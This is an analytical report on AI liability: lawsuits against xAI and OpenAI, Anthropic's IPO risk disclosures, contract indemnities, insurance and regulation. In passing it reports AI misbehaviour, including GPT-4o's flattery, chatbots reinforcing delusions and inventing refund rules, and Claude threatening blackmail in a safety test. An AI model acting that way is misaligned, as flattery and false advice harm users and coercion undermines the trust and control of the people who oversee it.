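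Oregon and Virginia did not sue SpaceX until November 2026, ten months after the international uproar (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). Oregon accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety features and hiding known risks (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The company replied that it had tightened its protections earlier in the year, and that the people responsible had broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards. xAI had already sued some of its users in July.

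### Eight states sue OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls five weeks later. In October it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users with delusions or thoughts of suicide, with advice from more than 170 mental health clinicians. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In August the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards.

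On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI answered that it had built protections for young people "that many other AI products lack". The states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports.

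The suits are too recent to have changed a model. OpenAI made its main corrections before them, following private lawsuits and heavy press coverage, and it isn't possible to tell how much each contributed. However, OpenAI knew long before anyone sued that teenagers were using ChatGPT, and it introduced parental controls only after the Raines sued.

The amounts at stake are much larger than the small sums Air Canada and Aesthetify had to pay over their chatbots. Meta lost $942 million in litigation that used a similar consumer protection strategy. The gap reflects how serious the alleged harms are and how many people use ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence that courts treat developers more harshly for the same mistake.

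Lawsuits can also hurt a developer's reputation by making its internal decisions public. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, describes the early cases against OpenAI in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Several complaints allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved GPT-4o's launch forward to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. One also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the tests short.

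Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that reputational damage from lawsuits deters companies more than the money they have to pay. One of the studies is about criminal fraud, where the victims are often customers or investors. It is therefore more relevant to harm to a developer's own users, such as a teenager who uses ChatGPT, than to harm to other people, such as a stranger in a photograph that somebody gives to Grok.

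| Episode | First correction | Time taken | Most visible pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery (2025) | New system prompt, then the previous model | 4 days from the update | Users |
| Grok's praise of Hitler (2025) | Removal of an instruction | Under a day | Public reaction |
| Grok's sexualised images (2025–26) | Limits on who could make images, then on what they could make | About two weeks | Governments and the press |
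| ChatGPT and suicide (2025) | Parental controls, then a model update | 5 weeks from the first death suit, 2 months for the model | Private lawsuits and the press |

Developers responded fastest when the failure was public, embarrassing and easy to reverse. No business customer visibly forced the correction in any of these episodes. Airlines and banks may have complained privately, but OpenAI and xAI had strong reasons to act even without such complaints.

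### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Its filing used 69,800 words to describe the risks, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's listing, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its business would be harmed if bad actors used its models to cause damage, or if its safeguards failed to prevent such misuse. That warning applies whether people use the model through Claude or through another company's product. The misuse that drew attention included cyberattacks and biological weapons, and people would have a clear reason to ask who trained a model used for either. They are less likely to trace false refund advice back to Anthropic.

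Anthropic also depends on a small number of customers and distribution channels for much of its revenue, and it named SpaceX and Microsoft among the customers. Losing one of these would hurt it in a way that losing one airline customer would not. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue had reached $16.8 billion by the third quarter of 2026. If a loss of trust in Claude cost Anthropic just 1% of that, it would lose $168 million every quarter, whereas an airline earns its money from flights rather than from its chatbot.

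A company can damage its reputation with some customers by being too careful. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic warned of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute and said other customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. By June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to Fortune (2026). But members of the public rewarded Anthropic's refusal, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

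Critics of the filing think Anthropic left out too much. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that AI companies should have to produce a second prospectus about the risks to everybody else. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to look like a normal company. A prospectus describes what might cost shareholders money, so harms that cost them nothing would not normally appear in it.

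### What strengthens and weakens the incentive

Two reasons to care about a model's faults apply to developers but not deployers. The same fault can recur across all of a developer's customers, so the losses add up even when each is small. And if people lose trust in the model, they lose trust in almost everything the developer sells.

Anonymity weakens a developer's reputational incentive for safety, since customers can't avoid a developer they have never heard of. A shortage of rivals weakens it too, since an airline gains little by switching if every good model sometimes invents refund rules. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, says that Anthropic needs to keep customers' trust, but also to embed itself so deeply in their businesses that switching would be almost impossible. If it becomes that hard to replace, it will have less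 need of their trust.

### A reputation the whole industry shares

Anthropic also warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI (the most capable models) could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to a backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did no harm.

Experiments give some support to this fear. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants, who read about a mistake by a government algorithm or a government employee, for example in deciding on benefits. Participants then judged how likely a different algorithm or employee was to make a mistake. They generalised from one algorithm to another more than from one person to another, because they saw algorithms as more alike.

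*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) found something similar for bad behaviour. In the first experiment, with 720 people, an assistant's immoral act made participants think worse of that assistant and of others of its kind, whether it was a chatbot or a human. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name. Participants still held an AI assistant's act against other AIs, but they no longer held a human assistant's act against other humans.

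Neither paper compared well-known brands. Someone who hears that Grok has praised Hitler may think worse of chatbots in general but keep using Claude, or even switch to it. The public's response to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that at least some users can tell the companies apart.

A developer has a stronger incentive to prevent an incident if customers would desert only that developer than if they would turn against AI in general. Suppose an incident would destroy $8 billion of future profits, and a developer could reduce the risk of it by 1 percentage point for $30 million. If customers would desert only that developer, the precaution saves it an expected $80 million and is worth buying. If they would turn against AI in general, and four equal developers would share the loss, the precaution saves the developer that buys it only $20 million, less than its cost, while the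 other three save $60 million between them without paying anything.

Shared damage gives the companies a reason to watch one another. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American utilities set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, because a second accident anywhere could have ended the industry. AI developers could do the same. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own, but it won't slow down developing its most capable models unless the rest of the industry does too.

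### Why reputation is a weak restraint on severe harms

Reputation works through repeated mistakes. Customers notice them, some leave, and the company improves. OpenAI could see within days that people disliked an update that made its model too flattering, and it could go back to the old model. With a disaster that happens once, it would have no earlier mistakes to learn from and could not undo the damage afterwards.

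Like a lawsuit, a damaged reputation can't cost a company more than the company is worth. Ramakrishnan illustrates this limit for lawsuits with a developer worth $5 billion whose model has a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of damage if the developer takes no precautions. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The last three columns of the table below are calculated from Ramakrishnan's figures.

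| Programme | Total cost | Remaining risk | Extra cost over the previous step | Expected harm avoided by that step | Developer's own expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million | $20 million |

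Every step is worth taking for society. A developer that thinks only of its own losses stops at the basic programme.

Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue for negligence over strict liability. If a court would excuse a developer that had taken reasonable care, the better programmes are worth paying for because they give the developer a chance to survive the disaster. Reputation could work in the same way if the public forgave careful companies. But customers can't easily judge how careful a developer was, and they may not try to after a catastrophe.

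The leading developers are worth far more than $5 billion, so they would reach this limit only in an enormous disaster. Most deployers would reach it much sooner. For severe harms, the larger company, often the developer, may therefore have the stronger incentive. Both incentives would be too weak if the damage exceeded what any company could pay. Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

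Some severe harms could also start where no customer would see them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods before releasing them, to speed up their own research. During that time, deployers and outside users cannot notice or publicise problems. At Anthropic, Claude writes much of the code and does a growing share of the research, including safety research, and the company told investors that misbehaviour in this work could introduce weaknesses into future models.

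Fear of blame can even reduce safety. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers that only they can find. The prospect of bad publicity has the same effect. Anthropic attracted alarming headlines when it published a test in which Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. A developer that never ran the test would have avoided those headlines, even though society needs developers to look for such problems.

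### Regulators, staff and investors

Governments can also block a developer's product, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok, without waiting for customers to notice a problem. California requires the largest developers to publish how they guard against catastrophic risks, and New York will do so from January 2027. These laws apply to developers, not to an airline that uses their models. Ramakrishnan sees an urgent need for regulation before harm occurs, because lawsuits alone can discourage developers from looking for risks. Officials or neutral experts would check that developers investigate and reduce those risks.

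Government pressure doesn't always favour safety, however. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its models, and in June 2026 a federal order took two of the company's models offline. Developers therefore have to worry about keeping officials happy as well as preventing harm.

Employees know more than customers about what happens inside a developer, and they are hard to replace. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and warned that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Such a warning can hurt a developer that presents itself to customers as careful. But a resignation helps only if it changes what the remaining staff do, and it removes one of the people who cared most about safety.

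Investors can push developers toward safety or away from it. A shareholder group complained to the US securities regulator that SpaceX had not told investors about the departure of xAI's co-founders, but the complaint came four days after the shares began trading, when investors had already put their money in. Investors who want Anthropic to grow quickly may harm safety more than they help it. Mowshowitz reports that the company's business plan depends on using AI to improve its own AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

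Anthropic has tried to protect itself from some of that pressure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the long-term benefit of humanity, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of its directors. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, except the election of the trust's directors. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's spending on preventing a disaster may therefore depend more on the beliefs of a few people than on how its customers would react to one.

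## Indemnities, liability caps and insurance

An airline that has to compensate passengers misled by its chatbot can ask the firm that supplied the model to share the cost. Whether it gets anything depends mainly on their contract. An *indemnity* is a promise by one party to cover certain losses of the other or claims against it, such as a third party's lawsuit. A *liability cap* limits how much one party can owe the other. A *warranty* is a promise about the product. For example, a developer could in principle warrant that its model's answers are accurate.

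Developers' standard contracts leave deployers to bear most of the losses from false answers. If developers had to reimburse deployers for those losses, they would have a strong reason to reduce false answers, even if the deployers' customers had never heard of the developers.

### From claim to payment

Suppose passengers sue an airline over false refund advice. The airline must first notify its supplier. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require prompt notice and reasonable cooperation, and Anthropic can refuse to pay if late notice seriously harms the defence. The supplier then checks whether its indemnity covers the claim and whether any exclusion applies. If it accepts the claim, it runs the defence and pays the judgment or settlement.

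If the indemnity doesn't cover the claim, the airline pays the passengers itself. It can still claim that the supplier broke the contract, but it would have to allow 45 days for informal talks and then go to arbitration, in San Francisco or Dublin in Anthropic's case. That would hardly be worth doing over the C$812 that Air Canada had to pay Moffatt. Small losses therefore stay with the deployer regardless of the contract's terms, unless there are enough of them to combine.

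When the supplier's indemnity covers a claim, the supplier chooses the lawyers and decides whether to settle. The airline may want to settle quickly because its name is in the headlines, while the supplier may prefer to fight to discourage similar claims against its other customers. Under Anthropic's terms, the airline can reject a settlement that makes it admit wrongdoing, but it can't force Anthropic to settle.

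Contracts can also affect who gets blamed. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement bars OpenAI and its customers from making public statements about their relationship without each other's written permission. An airline that wanted to blame an error on OpenAI's model might therefore have to ask OpenAI first. This could help explain why companies rarely name their suppliers after an incident, although they may also keep quiet because blaming a supplier looks like an excuse. Anthropic's publicity clause has no such ban and allows Anthropic to name its customers publicly unless they opt out.

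### What four suppliers promise

Anthropic began to protect business customers against copyright claims in late 2023. Microsoft, Adobe, OpenAI, IBM and Google already did, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. The main protection these suppliers offer is still for intellectual property (IP), which includes copyright and patents. The table summarises their standard business terms, which a large customer may be able to change.

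| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the supplier covers | IP claims over its services and their output | IP claims over training data and output | IP claims over training data and output | IP claims, including over output |
| Main conditions | Customer used the safety features and did not alter the output | Paid use; customer did not alter the output | Paid use of a listed service | Paid use; customer kept required safeguards on |
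| Claims the customer covers | Those about its application, content or breaches | Those about its inputs, its data or banned uses | Those about its data and applications | Those alleging that its use broke the law or harmed someone |
| Accuracy of answers | No warranty | No warranty | Warning that output may be inaccurate | No warranty |
| Cap on most other claims | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | Generally 12 months' fees |

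None of the four has promised to pay when a model gives bad advice to a customer's own customers. OpenAI makes its customers "solely responsible" for checking that answers are accurate and suitable. Anthropic also requires its customers to tell users not to rely on factual claims without checking them independently. A deployer's contract may require it to display such a warning, but the Hamm ruling against Aesthetify suggests that a court may not accept the warning as a defence.

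Even the copyright protection has large gaps. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, exclude output that the customer has modified or used with products that OpenAI did not supply. Anthropic has a similar exclusion. An airline's chatbot always combines the model with the airline's own documents and booking software, so either supplier could argue that the exclusion applies. OpenAI also withdraws its protection if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. This gives deployers a financial reason to keep the copyright filters on, but there is no equivalent for false answers.

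Google Cloud covers IP claims over both its training data and the model's output. The protection excludes use paid for with free credits, according to Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*, from Synthedia, also quotes a clause that excludes products Google has not fully released. A deployer that tries a new model early, when it is probably least reliable, therefore has the least protection.

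The suppliers ask for indemnities in return. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement makes the customer cover any third party's claim related to the customer's application, such as an airline's chatbot. Anthropic's version looks narrower because it mentions only the customer's inputs, the customer's data, and uses that break Anthropic's rules. But Anthropic could argue that a claim about false refund advice is "related to" the airline's inputs and data, because the passenger's question is an input and the airline's refund page is data the airline provided.

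In its April 2026 version for US government buyers, OpenAI dropped the customer's indemnity and stopped applying the cap to injury or death caused by the supplier's negligence. An airline may not be able to negotiate the same changes. US law generally forbids federal agencies to promise open-ended payments, so OpenAI had little choice about the indemnity if it wanted their business.

For ordinary business customers, OpenAI's terms seem to have changed little since May 2025. ConductAtlas, a website that monitors companies' terms, quotes the same exclusion of indirect losses from an agreement dated 1 January 2026, and its summary gives the same 12-month cap. By November 2026, OpenAI's terms also made customers responsible for what agents do on their behalf, including purchases.

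Smaller suppliers may offer less protection. The website State of AI reports that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and only 33% offered an IP indemnity. It credits these March 2025 figures to TermScout, which analyses contracts, and CodeX, a legal technology centre at Stanford. The figures are only a rough guide, because they are second-hand and the same page gives a cap for Anthropic that doesn't match Anthropic's current terms.

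### A $2 million claim

Suppose an airline pays a developer $100,000 a year for the model behind its chatbot. The chatbot gives the same false refund advice to thousands of passengers, who together win $2 million from the airline. The contract caps the developer's liability at 12 months' fees, or $100,000.

| How the contract treats false advice | Developer pays | Airline pays |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity covers it without a cap | $2,000,000 | $0 |
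| Indemnity covers it up to three times annual fees | $300,000 | $1,700,000 |
| Indemnity excludes it, but the developer broke another promise | At most $100,000 | At least $1,900,000 |
| Indemnity excludes it, and the developer broke no promise | $0 | $2,000,000 |

The first row shows how OpenAI and Anthropic treat a covered copyright claim, because their caps don't apply to indemnities. The second reflects a trend that State of AI describes, in which vendors negotiate caps of two or three times the annual contract value even for IP claims. The last row is the most likely outcome for false advice under all four suppliers' standard terms. To reach the third row with OpenAI, the airline would have to show something like a serious mismatch between the service and OpenAI's documentation.

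A deployer may also have to cover the developer's losses. If the passengers also sued OpenAI, its May 2025 agreement would let it seek payment from the airline for its damages and legal fees. The liability cap doesn't limit what either side owes under an indemnity, so the airline could owe far more than the $100,000 it spends on the model each year.

For everyday errors, the missing warranty protects developers more than the liability cap does. In the earlier example of a developer with 1,000 deployers, a $500,000 training fix was worth making if the developer received at least 2.5% of the $20 million a year it would save. If each deployer paid $100,000 in fees and could claim up to that amount for a $1 million incident, the developer would bear 10% of the losses, and the fix would save it $2 million a year. Even a low cap can therefore leave a developer with many customers enough incentive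 to fix errors, but only if it owes them something for those errors, and under the standard terms it usually owes them nothing for a false answer.

The cap does matter for severe harms. If the same airline's chatbot contributed to $10 billion of damage, the $100,000 cap would be 0.001% of the loss.

### The vendor in the middle

Many deployers have no contract with the developer because they buy from a vendor, which contracts separately with the developer. *AI and accountability* (2025), by the law firm A&O Shearman, calls the vendor's position the "squeezed middle" because customers demand strong protection from the vendor, which may be unable to get the same protection from the developer.

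Suppose the airline pays a vendor $500,000 a year, and the vendor spends $100,000 of that on the model. To win the airline's business, the vendor has promised to cover losses from false advice up to twice its annual fees. After the $2 million claim, the vendor owes the airline $1 million. It can recover at most $100,000 of this from the developer and will probably recover nothing. The airline and the vendor each lose about $1 million, and the developer may not hear about the claim.

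This gives the vendor a good reason to improve its retrieval software and filters. The vendor can also choose another model, but A&O Shearman warns that vendors may favour models in which they have a commercial interest. An airline that leaves the choice to its vendor may therefore not get the safest model.

### Why lost reputation stays with the deployer

Suppose the false advice also costs the airline $5 million in future profits because passengers stop flying with it. An indemnity that covered the whole claim would reimburse the $2 million that the passengers won, but the airline would still bear the $5 million in lost profits.

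The airline would have trouble recovering that $5 million in any other way. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits, business, revenue and goodwill (the value of a company's reputation and customer relationships). OpenAI's exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. Google's regional terms for Kaggle, a website for data scientists, exclude claims for "loss of reputation or goodwill", according to Google Cloud's *Regional Modifications*. Those terms don't cover Google's AI models, but they show that a supplier can exclude reputational losses explicitly.

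The airline would struggle to prove its loss even without these exclusions. It would need to show how many passengers left because of the chatbot rather than because of prices or delays. The loss would also be too small to detect in its share price.

A deployer therefore still has a reputational reason to be careful even if the developer covers all its legal costs. This supports part of the claim that deployers have the stronger incentive. But contracts don't transfer the deployer's reputational loss to the developer, so it can affect the developer only if the deployer pays less, complains or leaves.

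### Who should pay for a hallucination?

In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model what happens if the law moves liability between an AI developer and an expert, such as a doctor, who uses its AI. They call the expert the "operator", and her position resembles a deployer's.

The doctor can choose a safe treatment, which is worth 0 to her, or a risky one such as surgery, which is worth *V* to her. With probability *q*, surgery would cause the patient a harm *H*, which is larger than *V*. The doctor then also loses *d*, whoever compensates the patient. This loss is the damage to her reputation, but it also includes how much she cares about the patient. In an earlier version of the paper, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) call *d* "non-transferable".

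The AI recommends for or against surgery. With probability ρ it is reliable and gives the right recommendation. Otherwise it hallucinates, which in the model means that it guesses at random. For a cost of *k*, the doctor can check the recommendation, and if it is a hallucination she finds out with probability *m*. If the AI recommends surgery and she operates without checking, she expects to gain:

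V − (1 − β)(γH + d)

Here β is the probability that the surgery is safe, given the AI's recommendation. γ is 1 if the operator is liable and has to compensate a harmed patient, and 0 if the developer is liable, in which case *H* drops out of the operator's calculation.

The paper's numerical example uses V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. If the AI is reliable half the time, β is 0.875. A liable doctor then expects to gain 4 − 0.125 × 24 = 1 if she operates without checking. If the developer is liable instead, she expects 4 − 0.125 × 4 = 3.5. The table below extends this calculation to a doctor who checks first and doesn't operate if she finds a hallucination, and to a doctor with much more reputation to lose:

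| Reputational damage | Who compensates the patient | Gain without checking | Gain with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Operator | 1.00 | **1.87** |
| 4 | Developer | **3.50** | 2.37 |
| 20 | Operator | −1.00 | **1.47** |
| 20 | Developer | 1.50 | **1.97** |

Bold marks the doctor's better choice. A doctor with little reputation to lose checks the AI only if she is liable, while one with a lot to lose checks even if the developer would pay. Reputation can therefore partly substitute for liability, which is consistent with the argument from blame.

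De Chiara and colleagues show that making the operator liable always gives her the right incentives to check the AI and to choose between the treatments, because she bears the whole cost of a mistake. Developer liability can distort these choices. It can make her reckless, which is the usual worry, but a doctor with a lot of reputation to lose may instead avoid the AI altogether, because she knows she wouldn't bother to check it and doesn't want to be blamed.

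The developer has the opposite incentives. In the model, operators can't see how much a developer has invested in accuracy, so the developer can't charge more for investing. It therefore invests nothing if the operator is liable. If the developer is liable, it invests until further improvement would cost more than it would save in compensation.

Making the AI reliable one percentage point more often reduces the chance of harm by 0.15 points, since the surgery is dangerous 30% of the time and a random guess is wrong half the time. If nobody checks the AI, this saves the developer 0.0015 × 20 = 0.03 in expected compensation. If the doctor checks and catches 80% of hallucinations, it saves only 0.006. With the paper's formula for the cost of improving accuracy, and an AI that starts out reliable half the time, the results are as follows:

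| Who is liable | Reputational damage | Does the operator check? | Reliability after investment | Chance of harm per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 4 | Yes | 50% | 1.5% |
| Developer | 4 | No | 63% | 5.5% |
| Developer | 20 | Yes | 53% | 1.4% |

The last two rows show why pressure on deployers may not lead to better models. When the operator has more reputation to lose, patients are much safer, but the developer improves its AI less because the operator catches most of the mistakes. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that stronger reputational concerns can reduce the AI's accuracy, sometimes by more than is efficient. Better checking can have the same effect.

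Which rule is better depends on how reliable the AI already is. With the paper's figures, operator liability produces the larger combined benefit for the operator and developer, after compensation to patients, until the AI is reliable about 65% of the time. Above that, developer liability is better because checking adds less and the developer's investment matters more. Operator liability can be better only if it leads the operator to check and checking is worthwhile. For low-risk uses, where the doctor would follow a favourable recommendation whoever was liable, developer liability is always better.

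Of the liability rules in this model, standard contracts most resemble operator liability, because courts make deployers pay and the contracts leave the loss with them. If the model is right, deployers have good reasons to supervise their chatbots, but developers have too little reason to improve accuracy. We can't use the model to judge whether today's AI has passed the point at which developers should pay, because its figures are illustrative and answering a customer's question about refunds is very different from making a choice about surgery.

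De Chiara and colleagues also make two assumptions that understate developers' motivation. They assume that the developer has no reputation of its own, but OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o within days when ChatGPT's users complained. They also assume that customers can't see how accurate a model is, but some customers, such as Ryanair, compare models on real questions themselves. They show that if accuracy were fully visible, operator liability would give both the operator and the developer the right incentives, because the developer could charge for a better model. Public testing could therefore partly replace developer liability.

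### Copyright promises as a commitment

The model could also explain why suppliers promise to cover copyright claims. A customer can't inspect everything a developer did to keep copied material out of the AI's answers. But if the developer has to pay for failures, the customer has reason to believe it will try to prevent them. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's copyright promise encourages customers to adopt its AI and commits Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement.

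By the same reasoning, a developer could make its accuracy claims more believable by agreeing to pay for false answers. Developers have good reasons not to. A false answer about refunds may come from an airline's own out-of-date page, and the developer would have to investigate thousands of small claims to find the cause of each. An airline with full protection might also stop checking the answers. Copyright claims are fewer, and they often concern training data that the developer chose.

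A narrower promise could avoid some of these problems. The developer could pay only when the airline's documents were correct, the airline had followed agreed testing procedures, and the model had still contradicted the documents. This resembles a third rule that De Chiara and colleagues examine, under which the developer is liable only if the operator checked the AI. That rule gives both sides responsibilities, but someone has to prove that the operator checked. It can also encourage operators to check low-risk answers just to shift liability to the developer.

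### Insurance

A deployer that can't recover its loss from a supplier may be able to recover it from an insurer. Ordinary business policies were mostly written before companies used chatbots, and many don't mention AI. Insurers have started to add wording that does. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available. They apply to general liability insurance, which covers claims such as injury, property damage and defamation.

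False refund advice usually causes only a financial loss, so a company would more often claim on its professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in its services. The US insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for such policies, which would rule out claims arising from almost any use of AI. Not every insurer uses these exclusions, and a deployer may not find out whether its policy covers a chatbot until it makes a claim.

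Insurers worry about AI partly because many policyholders depend on the same few models. An insurer can usually count on its customers' accidents happening at different times, but if a developer releases a faulty update, AI systems at thousands of companies could start giving wrong answers on the same day.

Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla's policy is meant to pay when an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it, for example if a chatbot's share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Wrong answers alone would not trigger such a policy if the chatbot's accuracy had not fallen.

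Insurance can make a deployer more or less careful. Suppose an airline could spend $50,000 a year on tests that would reduce the annual chance of a $2 million claim by 5 percentage points. Without insurance, the airline would save an expected $100,000 a year, so the tests would be worth buying. If its policy left it to pay only the first $250,000 of a claim, it would save an expected $12,500 and have no financial reason to run them. The insurer would save the other $87,500, so it could offer the airline a $40,000 discount for testing and both would be better off.

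Insurers can reward good testing only if they can tell it from bad. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, checks AI agents against its own safety standard before it insures them. But insurers have little experience of AI losses to help them estimate how much a particular safeguard reduces those losses. Excluding AI losses from a policy is cruder but may increase the deployer's incentive more, because the deployer then bears the whole loss. It may also lead a small company to switch off its chatbot.

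Insurance does little to shift losses to the developer. An insurer that pays a claim generally takes over the deployer's right to recover the money from its supplier, but it gets no better rights than the deployer had. If the airline's contract didn't let it recover losses from a false answer, the insurer can't recover them either. Insurance also doesn't bring back passengers who have stopped trusting the airline.

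### Laws that limit what contracts can shift

Legislators can give developers duties that contracts can't remove. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue for negligence, but withdrew it in 2025. Two other EU laws remain, but neither does much about false refund advice.

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act determines who must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, such as systems that help choose job applicants. These requirements normally fall on the provider, the firm that supplies the system. As A&O Shearman explains, a deployer can become the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts another system to a high-risk use. A company that turned a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for rejecting job applicants would therefore take on most of the duties. The same can happen if a company puts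 its own name on a high-risk system, although in that case the Act allows the companies to divide the duties differently by contract.

The original supplier still generally has to give the new provider the information and technical help it needs, unless the supplier clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems also have to set out this help in a written agreement. These rules could give deployers better information about a model's weaknesses, but an airline's refund chatbot isn't normally high-risk. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission has proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

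A 2026 Colorado law divides fault between developers and deployers when an automated system contributes to discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. If a court awards rejected applicants $2 million and finds the developer 30% at fault, the developer owes $600,000, six times what it would owe under a $100,000 cap. The developer could still reclaim that money from the deployer under an indemnity like OpenAI's, unless the law also prevents this.

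The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has the widest reach. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. As De Chiara and colleagues note, its definition of a product includes software and AI systems, and injured people don't have to prove that the producer was careless. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, although a court can presume this in some technically complex cases.

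The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a passenger couldn't use it to claim back a fare. If a restaurant's chatbot gave a false answer about allergies and a customer ended up in hospital, she might be able to use it, but she would have to persuade a court that the problem was a defect in the software and not just wrong information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product.

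If several companies are liable for the same injury, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. These companies can include the maker of a defective component, and a language model inside another firm's product would probably count as one. Contracts between the companies can't limit the victim's claim, but they can affect how the companies divide the bill afterwards, subject to national law. A developer might therefore pay the victim and then demand the money from the deployer.

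That demand is worth little if the deployer can't pay. Suppose a court awards an injured person $10 million against a small company worth $1 million and the developer of its model. Even with a perfect indemnity, the developer would still pay at least $9 million. De Chiara and colleagues cite a 2005 finding by the economists Hay and Spier that making manufacturers cover what users can't pay may be desirable. For serious injuries, the directive could therefore give a developer more reason to care about small deployers than about large ones, even though large ones pay it more.

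## What deployers do to reduce their exposure

Contracts and insurance leave an airline with much of the cost of its chatbot's mistakes, so it has good reason to reduce those mistakes. But it can also protect itself in ways that do little for passengers, such as adding a warning that few people read.

### What each measure does

An airline worried about false refund advice has eight main options:

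| Measure | Effect on wrong answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the chatbot | Ends them | Customers lose the correct answers too |
| Narrow its scope | Ends them on the excluded topics | Customers need another way to get help with those topics |
| Ground answers in approved documents | Makes invented rules less likely | The chatbot repeats any mistake in the documents |
| Filter outputs | Stops the kinds of error that somebody foresaw | Misses other errors and blocks some correct answers |
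| Test before launch | Finds errors, which somebody then has to fix | Misses rare failures |
| Monitor conversations | Shortens the time an error goes on | The first customers have already had bad advice |
| Route cases to staff | Catches some errors in difficult cases | Takes staff time, and rushed staff may approve anything |
| Add a disclaimer | None, though some customers may check the answer | Customers may ignore it |

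Combining a filter with human review can be expensive. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and 6% of them are wrong. A filter holds back suspicious answers for staff to check. It catches 80% of the 600 wrong answers, but also stops 5% of the 9,400 correct ones. Staff then have 950 answers to check every day, about half of them correct, and 120 wrong answers still reach customers. If each check takes four minutes, staff spend 63 hours a day on them, which is the work of about eight full-time employees.

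The airline could avoid some of that work by having staff answer refund questions instead of the chatbot. More passengers would have to wait for a person, but none would get false refund advice from the chatbot.

### Less harm or less blame

A disclaimer mostly reduces the deployer's blame, unlike correcting an out-of-date refund page, which reduces harm because fewer passengers get bad advice. In 2024, the news site The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for business owners was telling them to break the law, for example by saying that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened the warning that its answers were not legal advice. An employer who believed the chatbot could still have illegally taken workers' tips.

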